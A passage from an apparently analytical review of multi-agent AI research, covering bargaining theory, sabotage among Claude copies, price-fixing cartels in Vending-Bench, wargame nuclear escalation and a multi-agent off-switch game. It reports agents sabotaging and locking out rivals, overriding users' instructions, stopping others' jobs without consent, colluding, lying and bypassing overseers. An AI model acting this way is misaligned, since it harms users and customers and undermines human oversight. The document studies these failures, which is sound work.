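Most of these experiments reduce teamwork to a single choice or a test score. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* used a freer activity, the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players make up a story together. The researchers measured creativity and cohesion in the text of 985 games played by people. They then had language models play seven of the games with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. The AI groups were more cohesive and less creative than the human ones, and giving the agents personas didn't bring them to the human level.

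Seven games are too few for firm conclusions, and text-based measures may miss what players would call a good story. But the result is consistent with how Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents voted and with the identical choices Anthropic's agents made. Groups of agents reach agreement more easily than people do, but have more trouble contributing something new to the group.

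## Conflict between agents with different goals

Agents that work for different people may want the same appointment or the same budget, or one may want a high price and the other a low one. Conflicting goals alone don't mean they will fight. A fight uses up things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree in advance on whatever division the fight would have produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states so often fail to reach such agreements. He looked for reasons why two sides that count the costs correctly might still go to war, leaving aside cases of irrational leaders.

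### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, B has a 0.4 probability, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A does better with any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B does better as long as A gets less than 0.7, which leaves B more than 0.3. So both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting.

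In general, if the war costs A *c*₁ and B *c*₂, both prefer to give A a share *x* whenever

*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a peaceful deal. Military strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, both sides would prefer any split that gave A between 0.8 and 1 to war. So one side's strength and greed, or the lack of a world police to stop it, isn't enough to explain a war. The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide what they are fighting over.

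### Private information and bluffing

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and will concede at most 0.4. A still wants at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both.

This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because A and B could compare their evidence and discover the range. Fearon argues that each has a reason to lie. If claiming to be strong won better terms, weak states would do it too, so nobody would believe the claim. Proving strength can also give away a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they conceded little. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Explaining Japan's plan to the Russians might have corrected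 their mistake, but it could also have helped them prepare. A state can make its claims more believable by mobilising troops, but that also raises the risk of war.

### Promises that one side will want to break

Even if A and B agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A needs at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 to give up a surprise attack. B expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from attacking first, so it will let A have at most 0.55. No split will keep both sides from attacking, because the advantage of striking first (0.3) is greater than their combined losses from fighting (0.2). Fearon compares such opponents to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't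 help the gunslingers, since the one who is killed can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself, but it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes every other bargaining problem harder to solve.

A change in power creates a similar difficulty. Suppose A and B divide 1 unit this year and another next year, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 to 0.9 in between. A war this year would settle both years. B would expect to get 0.7 a year from it, or 1.3 in total after subtracting the war's cost of 0.1. If B waits, its expected gain from a war next year will be 0.1 minus the same cost, or nothing, so A will be able to demand that year's whole unit. Even if A gives B all of this year's unit, B ends up with only 1. Both would do better than in a war if B got 0.7 in each year, but A can't credibly promise to honour that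 once it is stronger, so B attacks now.

Fearon finds prizes that cannot be divided a less convincing explanation for conflict, because parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia families have done to share out building contracts. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should be king of Spain. Alternating kings would have been possible in principle, but domestic politics ruled it out. Powell (2006) argues that even when a prize is indivisible, both sides prefer some settlements to fighting, and that the real problem is again commitment, since the loser of a lottery may refuse to accept the result.

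### What changes when the parties are AI agents

AI agents could reduce honest disagreement. Copies of one model that see the same evidence should make similar estimates, and an agent needs only seconds to read everything the other side discloses. But agents would still have an incentive to bluff, because that incentive comes from their principals' interests. An agent selling a car has as much reason to hide the lowest price it would accept as the car's owner would.

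Deposits and contracts enforced by a platform could solve some commitment problems. In other settings, software may increase the advantage of striking first. An agent with administrator rights can lock its rivals out of a system almost instantly, which may leave them unable to retaliate.

Disputes over something that can't be divided may be harder for agents to settle than for states. An agent's instructions can rule out compromises, as domestic politics can for a state. For example, an agent told to rewrite a program in the language Rust can't settle for rewriting half of it. The agent also usually has no money to offer the other side and no authority to trade one demand for another.

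Agents may also ignore the costs of fighting, which fall mostly on their principals. Fearon acknowledged that leaders sometimes start wars because others bear the costs, but he left such cases out of his model. If both agents treat their costs as zero in the example above, the range of settlements they would both accept shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to just 0.6.

### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied mild disputes, in which users' requests competed but reasonable compromises existed. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four settings. In each, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They also tested teams whose agents couldn't message one another.

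In the research budget setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a token allowance for overnight jobs. One group of four needed 288 million tokens but had only 100 million. In the merge queue, four programmers each wanted a fix included in shared software before a release, but there was time to test only some of the fixes. In the clinic, the calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient displaced a routine one, whom the agents then had to rebook. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.

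| Setting | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of released fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

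In the remaining setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one member had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

Without the message channel, the research teams' scores fell to 7% and 2%. Scores did not fall like this in the clinic, where agents could read shared notes about each patient. Opus 5 scored higher there without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

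These scores measure the group's total, so a lower score doesn't always mean that everyone lost. A coordinator can raise the total by cancelling one researcher's unimportant jobs, and that researcher might have preferred an agent of their own. But larger research teams did worse largely because they spent tokens on jobs that never finished, which helped nobody.

Many agents in large teams did nothing. In research teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. The idle agents weren't free riding, since an idle agent gets nothing for its user. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

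GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, compared with 0.6 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this kind of interference usually had higher totals than other runs of the same scenario, but a higher total doesn't help a user whose job was stopped. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against people's, so the favourable figures for Claude should be read with some caution.

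In the group orders, at least one agent overrode the special request in 65 to 77% of runs. Timing explains part of the problem. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it checked out before seeing the message. Those orders met the request 19 to 36% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% when the agent had seen the message.

Different remedies worked in different settings:

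- For the research budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.
- In the merge queue, they told every agent the release manager's priorities and had a leader drop the least important fix. This raised both models to 97%.
- In the clinic, they told agents not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% and 91.8%, above the coordinator's, though the coordinator might have improved with the same instructions.
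- For group orders, software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs and 62% of Sonnet 5's. Simply running them again rescued 46% and 30%, and putting one agent in charge of checkout did no better than that.

None of these remedies made the users want the same thing. Most need somebody with the authority to set priorities or procedures, which a laboratory or clinic has and a group of strangers may not. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that developers mostly design models to satisfy one dominant user, so a single agent coordinating for sixteen users won't automatically judge fairly among them.

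Paliskara and colleagues did not test human assistants, so their results can't show whether people would have done better. They are turning 74 of the scenarios into a public benchmark called MAMUBench. Few researchers will be able to afford to use it, because a single run with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Three copies and one program

The conflict was much sharper among three Claude copies that Anthropic told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each copy had its own computer and access to a shared one that held the working program, written in Python. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

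Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, using increasingly aggressive methods. They shut down rivals' programs, took away rivals' access and disguised their own software so the others wouldn't remove it.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if every agent agreed to stop or agreed on a way to settle the matter. Claude Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

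Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests, because in some episodes with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. More capable agents could use force sooner and more effectively. Anthropic concludes that being skilled at a task doesn't make agents better at getting along.

### Why the agents assumed hostility

The agents had some reason to be suspicious. An agent that makes a change twice and finds it gone both times has good evidence that somebody is removing it on purpose. But it hasn't considered that the other agent may also be following orders. When it protects its own version, it destroys the other agent's work, which gives that agent the same evidence of hostility. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safe makes the other less safe.

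In Fearon's account, states hide information because they benefit from doing so. These agents had much less to gain from secrecy at the start, and could have cleared up the misunderstanding by sharing their instructions. In the episodes that ended well, they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Anthropic attributes the older models' endless escalation to a failure to consider what the others were trying to do. Training may contribute to this failure if a model has learned mainly to serve one user, and so has seldom met an obstacle that was a colleague working for someone else rather than an error to get around.

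Understanding one another didn't settle the agents' dispute, because the program could end up in only one language. Striking first also gave an agent an advantage, since one that stopped to ask questions might lose its access before getting an answer. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting the others off and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless struggle that would leave the program unusable.

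### Whether a truce is a success

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. No user got the program they had asked for, but this was still a good result because the instructions contradicted one another, and only the people who gave them could say which should take priority.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language produced the best-performing program. The losers handed the project to the Rust agent, abandoning their own users' instructions. The Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

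A contest is a sensible way to award a prize that can't be divided, like the Mafia's lottery, and this one left a working program. But a lawyer who negotiates a settlement needs the client's consent, and these agents didn't have their users' consent. A user might have wanted Go because the staff knew the language, in which case speed was irrelevant. An agent that gives up its user's claim after a courteous argument is also easy to exploit. The contest would be easier to defend if the agents kept the losing versions and told all three users, who could then reverse the decision. Anthropic's figure for truces measures how often the fighting stopped, and doesn't distinguish agents that asked their users to choose from agents that chose for them.

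### Negotiating with and without people

Experiments on bargaining allow a more direct comparison with humans. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so trade could benefit everyone. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played from the same starting positions. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and language models up to 62%. A program written for the game, which worked out the other players' valuations from the trades they accepted, reached up to 80% in some versions.

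The totals were similar, but people and language models traded differently. People proposed trades that looked fair, and other people often rejected them. The models proposed generous trades, which other models usually accepted. Since people and models never played together, the experiment can't show how a generous model would fare against a tougher human.

Other evidence suggests that AI agents might negotiate badly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and small OpenAI models in a sale where the two sides' limits left room for a deal. It reports that people settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits, while GPT-4.1-mini drifted to $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, whether it was buying or selling. Some of the models playing the seller revealed their lowest price early, although their instructions forbade it. Revealing that price keeps private information from preventing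 a deal, but the seller gets less money.

Yet models don't always agree easily. *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* found that in role-plays where each side had an alternative to making a deal, models that weren't told to cooperate succeeded 50 to 60% less often than people had in earlier studies. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human figures came from different experiments, but telling models to cooperate clearly affects how often they succeed.

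To study how instructions affect negotiation, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write prompts for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, then held about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got less out of each one, while dominant agents got more. Theories of human negotiation predict the same, and so does Fearon's model, in which a state that demands more gets better terms if the other side gives in but runs a greater risk of war.

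Newer models seldom fail to agree, but they can be slow to do so. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer knew the likely demand for a product and the seller did not. The nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal players would have needed 1.25. Under the costs of delay that Liang and Xu assumed, the extra rounds wasted 21 to 34% of the possible gains. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. The study had no human players, but Liang and Xu cite experiments in which people bargaining with private information also agreed often, and did so with little delay.

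So bargaining between agents wastes value, but mostly through delay and bad deals. It rarely breaks down into anything like the wars Fearon describes. However, these agents could not attack each other, and the worst possible outcome was no sale.

### Simulated crises

Agents in wargames can choose to attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which eight agents each led an invented country through a 14-day crisis. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. In another early study, models playing through a crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national security experts.

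A later comparison with people found a smaller difference. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of business students had used in four simulations, including disputes over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models' choices matched the students' 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second, depending on the model. Both students and models took harsher measures in the second round. Gemini and Claude shifted the most, ChatGPT stayed fairly steady and the students were in between. No second set of students faced the same decisions, so it is hard to know how closely two groups of people would have matched each other.

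In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) reduced a crisis to a repeated choice between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as any player attacked. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. Four models played 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
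| Two players with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

Like the gunslingers, these agents never got another turn once attacked. In the basic version of the game, almost all attacks came in the first round. Non-binding messages helped keep the peace, but peace collapsed completely when the agents knew when the game would end, as backward induction predicts. No people played the game, so the results show how models respond to each change but not whether they are more warlike than humans.

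The most elaborate simulation, in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. When one side took any nuclear step, including a threat, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

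No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for models to escalate than to yield, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scenarios encouraged the second response, since some warned that a country would lose its allies if it backed down, and every game had a winner. A model that refuses to concede in such a game may only be trying to win it.

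GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons much more often under a deadline, in all eight of its games with a deadline and one of its six games without. Its opponents had come to expect restraint and were unprepared when it escalated. In one game, Claude had a large lead in the second-to-last turn, interpreted GPT-5.2's caution as weakening resolve, and then lost to a sudden nuclear threat.

Payne also built in accidents that replaced a player's action with a more forceful one. Only the player affected knew it was an accident, and some players took advantage of the opponent's belief that the action was deliberate to appear more reckless than they were. Both times that GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini made the only deliberate decision to start one.

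Models seem far more restrained when they answer a single question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an actual strike most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

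The gap with Payne's results is partly due to comparing a rate per turn with a rate per game. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9% chance of a strike per turn would produce at least one strike in about 26% of games. That is still well below Payne's 64%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios and the pressure of a rival who also escalates.

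Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Models could still influence the advice those humans receive, and that advice may vary by chance. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Two officials asking the same model the same question could easily get different recommendations.

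## Collusion at the expense of outsiders

Rivals who avoid a damaging fight may harm outsiders by doing so. A cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep their prices high instead of undercutting one another, depends on the same mechanisms as other cooperation. Its members expect to meet again, can see who has broken the agreement, and can punish whoever did.

### When a high price holds

Suppose *n* sellers pay the same wholesale price for the same product. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. If all the sellers charge the agreed high price, they make a total profit of *P* per round, or *P*/*n* each. After each round, another follows with probability *δ*.

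A seller who charges a penny less takes almost the whole of *P*, but only once. The others then cut their prices to the wholesale level for good, and nobody makes any more profit. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

(*P*/*n*) × 1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *P*

Dividing both sides by *P* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is one half for two sellers, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma, two thirds for three, and seven eighths for eight. The game lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average, so to sustain collusion the sellers must expect at least as many rounds as there are sellers.

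Cheating pays better if it takes longer to discover. If a price cut goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheat collects *P* twice, and the condition becomes *δ*² ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Chance of another round needed | If a price cut goes unnoticed for an extra round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 94% |

A round here is the time rivals need to react. Eight sellers who change their prices once a month must expect the market to last eight months for their cartel to hold, but eight minutes are enough if software changes the prices every minute. Fast, visible pricing therefore makes a cartel easier to sustain, even though it also helps customers compare prices.

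As in other repeated games, passing the threshold only makes cooperation possible, so the sellers still need a way to reach the high price.

### How human cartels hold and break

Blumberg (2022) notes in *Collusion Course* that some illegal cartels survive for decades and others collapse within a few years. Members have to agree on a price, keep newcomers out, catch cheats and hide all this from the authorities. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret discounts are cartels' main difficulty. A seller who loses customers can't easily tell whether a partner has cheated, demand has fallen or competitors outside the cartel have taken the business.

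Vitamin manufacturers dealt with this in the 1990s by meeting regularly to compare sales figures. But meetings leave evidence, and the people who attend them may talk. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has offered immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses, which puts the members in a prisoner's dilemma. In the vitamin case Rhône-Poulenc confessed, and Hoffmann-La Roche paid a fine of $500 million in 1999.

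### From pricing algorithms to language models

At first, software only carried out agreements people had made. In 2015, a man who sold posters online pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors through pricing programs that kept everyone to the agreed prices.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs could learn to collude on their own. Simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, without exchanging messages. Pairs of programs typically earned profits 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its own price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had therefore learned to punish price cuts, though more mildly than in the derivation above.

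The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, so some economists doubted that this would happen in a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for it among German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from price patterns.

Language models don't need the long training because they have already learned a good deal about pricing. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pairs of GPT-4 agents, told to maximise long-run profit, soon charged more than competitive prices. The gap was larger when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to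 avoid a price war.

Anthropic tested larger groups in 2026. Between three and eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, sold a product that cost each of them 10 wholesale. When they had a private message channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic connects this with how alike its agents are, since sellers that reason the same way can arrive at the same price without discussing it.

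Other simulated markets produced similar results. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers in which every model tested used the message channel to negotiate price floors. Huang and colleagues found that sellers could drift into high prices even without a channel. Warning the agents not to collude often failed to stop them when colluding was profitable and nothing in the market prevented it.

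### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs the Vending-Bench Arena competition, in which agents manage competing vending machines at the same location. Each agent buys stock, sets prices and can email its rivals. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

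Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 traces some of Opus 4.7's misbehaviour to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which had inadvertently made the model more dishonest, among other effects. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the bad behaviour, including forming illegal cartels, then disappeared.

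Anthropic's explanation mentions dishonesty but not cartels, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that broke an agreement, the kind of punishment that keeps cartel members from undercutting each other.

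The lying and the bids for power disappeared in Opus 4.8, but it was also much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 finished last despite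 its attempts to collude.

Agents also break their cartel agreements. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a July 2026 contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in which all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. A seller with a third of the customers at $2.15 earns about 22 cents for each bottle the three sell in total, while a seller with all the customers at $2.14 earns 64 cents. For the agreement to hold, a two-thirds chance of another round has to outweigh that gain.

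Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it also broke truces and invented bids from suppliers.

The models often recognized that they were in a simulation where no real customer would pay more, so they might behave better in a real shop. But Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical option, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that avoids collusion only because it might be caught is less reliable when nobody is checking.

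### Is silent price matching collusion?

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, even if the agreement never raises them. People who sent the messages that Anthropic's agents sent would probably be committing a crime. But a seller can generally match competitors' prices legally if there is no agreement, even if all the sellers profit. European law also covers looser forms of coordination, but still requires some kind of contact between the firms.

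Economists usually say that sellers are colluding if they charge more than the competitive price because they expect rivals to punish price cuts, even if the sellers have never communicated.

Identical prices don't prove collusion under either definition, because sellers who compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to the wholesale cost. Anthropic calls it collusion when its agents silently match prices, but doesn't report how far above 10 those prices were. Calvano and colleagues had better evidence, because they forced a price cut and observed the punishment that followed.

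Lawyers have argued for decades about whether the law can forbid silent collusion. Donald Turner objected in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order a seller to ignore what its competitors charge. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who collude silently have still chosen to do so, and that penalties could deter them. Turner's objection is weaker when software sets the prices. A regulator can't rerun a manager's decisions, but it can put a pricing program in a simulated market and see how it reacts when a competitor cuts its price. Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law ban programs that sustain high prices by punishing competitors' price cuts.

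This would be harder to apply to language models, because a sentence in the prompt can change their behaviour and they may recognise when they are being tested. A company is normally responsible for what its sales staff agree with a competitor, but the owner of an AI agent may never have discussed prices with a rival or read the agent's messages. Exempting such owners from responsibility would give every firm a reason not to check what its agents agree to. The ban on agreements between competitors also complicates any deal among AI developers to slow their work.

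### Groups that behave worse than their members

Cartel members intend to keep prices high, but a group can also harm outsiders without any member planning to. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams whose members had different roles. In ten tasks, the agents gave business advice in situations where real companies had got into trouble with US regulators. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

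Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 achieved more of the business goals than single agents did, but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. This was partly because single agents refused more often. On the consulting tasks, the gap in ethics scores was 2.92 points on a 1-to-7 scale, and still 2.27 without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also preferred the single agents' work, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a 0-to-1 scale.

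Shen and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the division of labour. An agent assigned only the financial projections didn't consider who might get hurt, while an agent assigned the whole job did. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their teammates ignored them and then stopped writing to them. The final proposal therefore drew mostly on agents that had no objections. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. People in large organisations fail in similar ways, though the experiment included no human teams for comparison.

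With a newer model, Opus 4.5, most of the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The two GPT models tested mostly showed no such gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low even when it worked alone. So teams aren't always less ethical than their members, but a developer who has tested only single agents can't know whether a team will behave less ethically.

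Similarly, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible (willing to let people correct them or switch them off) alone but not together. In the paper's example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. It can launch the campaign, cancel it, or ask a manager who knows what the campaigns would earn but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, though it is very unsure of both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with the first agent's estimate first.

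| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent cancels, the first does best by asking (0.49 against 0.48). But if the second agent launches, asking gives the manager a chance to run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money, so the first agent launches its own (−0.10 against −0.18). The second agent reasons in the same way, and the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes is for both to launch without asking.

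The problem goes away if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, because what one agent does then makes no difference to whether the other should ask. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a special case that small changes can break. However, their agents can't talk to each other, and the agent in the example prefers asking by only 0.01, so it was never very firmly under control.

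In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence agents, which receive a payoff of 6 each if both wait for approval and 3 each if both act without waiting. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in the stag hunt, so either agent may bypass its overseers merely because it expects the other to. The agents aren't colluding, since each acts to forestall the other.

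Some of the OpenAI agents that joined the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that these agents had probably begun to cheat before they found one another, so they may have used their peers' behaviour more as an excuse than been motivated by it.

### Teaching agents to help each other

Anderson reports that OpenAI believes one cause of the incident was training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which taught them to defer to other agents. Teams often lack this deference. In *CooperBench*, for example, coding agents carried on regardless of their partners' plans. But an agent that readily adopts a partner's plan may also adopt a plan to fix prices or cheat on a test.

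Training agents to compete has its own dangers, as Opus 4.7 showed, and removing that training left Opus 4.8 easier to swindle. Anderson discusses a third method, which rewards each agent for its own contribution to a shared result. This could encourage agents to claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it. Adding a monitor that penalises collusion doesn't solve the problem either, because agents may learn to collude more discreetly if collusion still earns a high reward when the monitor misses it.

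A developer could instead change what the reward counts. When three sellers raise the price of a drink by 50 cents and sell as many as before, they gain exactly what their customers lose. If the agents' reward also counted the customers' losses, the agents would gain nothing by colluding, but they could still earn a reward for cutting waste or sharing useful information. But a shopkeeper buying a sales agent would prefer one whose reward counts only the shop's profit. Developers would need some other reason to train agents this way, such as legal liability for what the agents agree to.

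An agent can refuse to collude without putting itself at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5. But a seller that stays out of a cartel can profit by undercutting it, so the refusals don't show that GPT-5.5 was trying to protect customers.

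## Models of the race between AI developers

The companies that train AI agents also have a cooperation problem. A developer that takes longer to test an AI system may lose customers, staff and influence to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone took longer. Much of the research on this problem builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

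### Trading safety for speed

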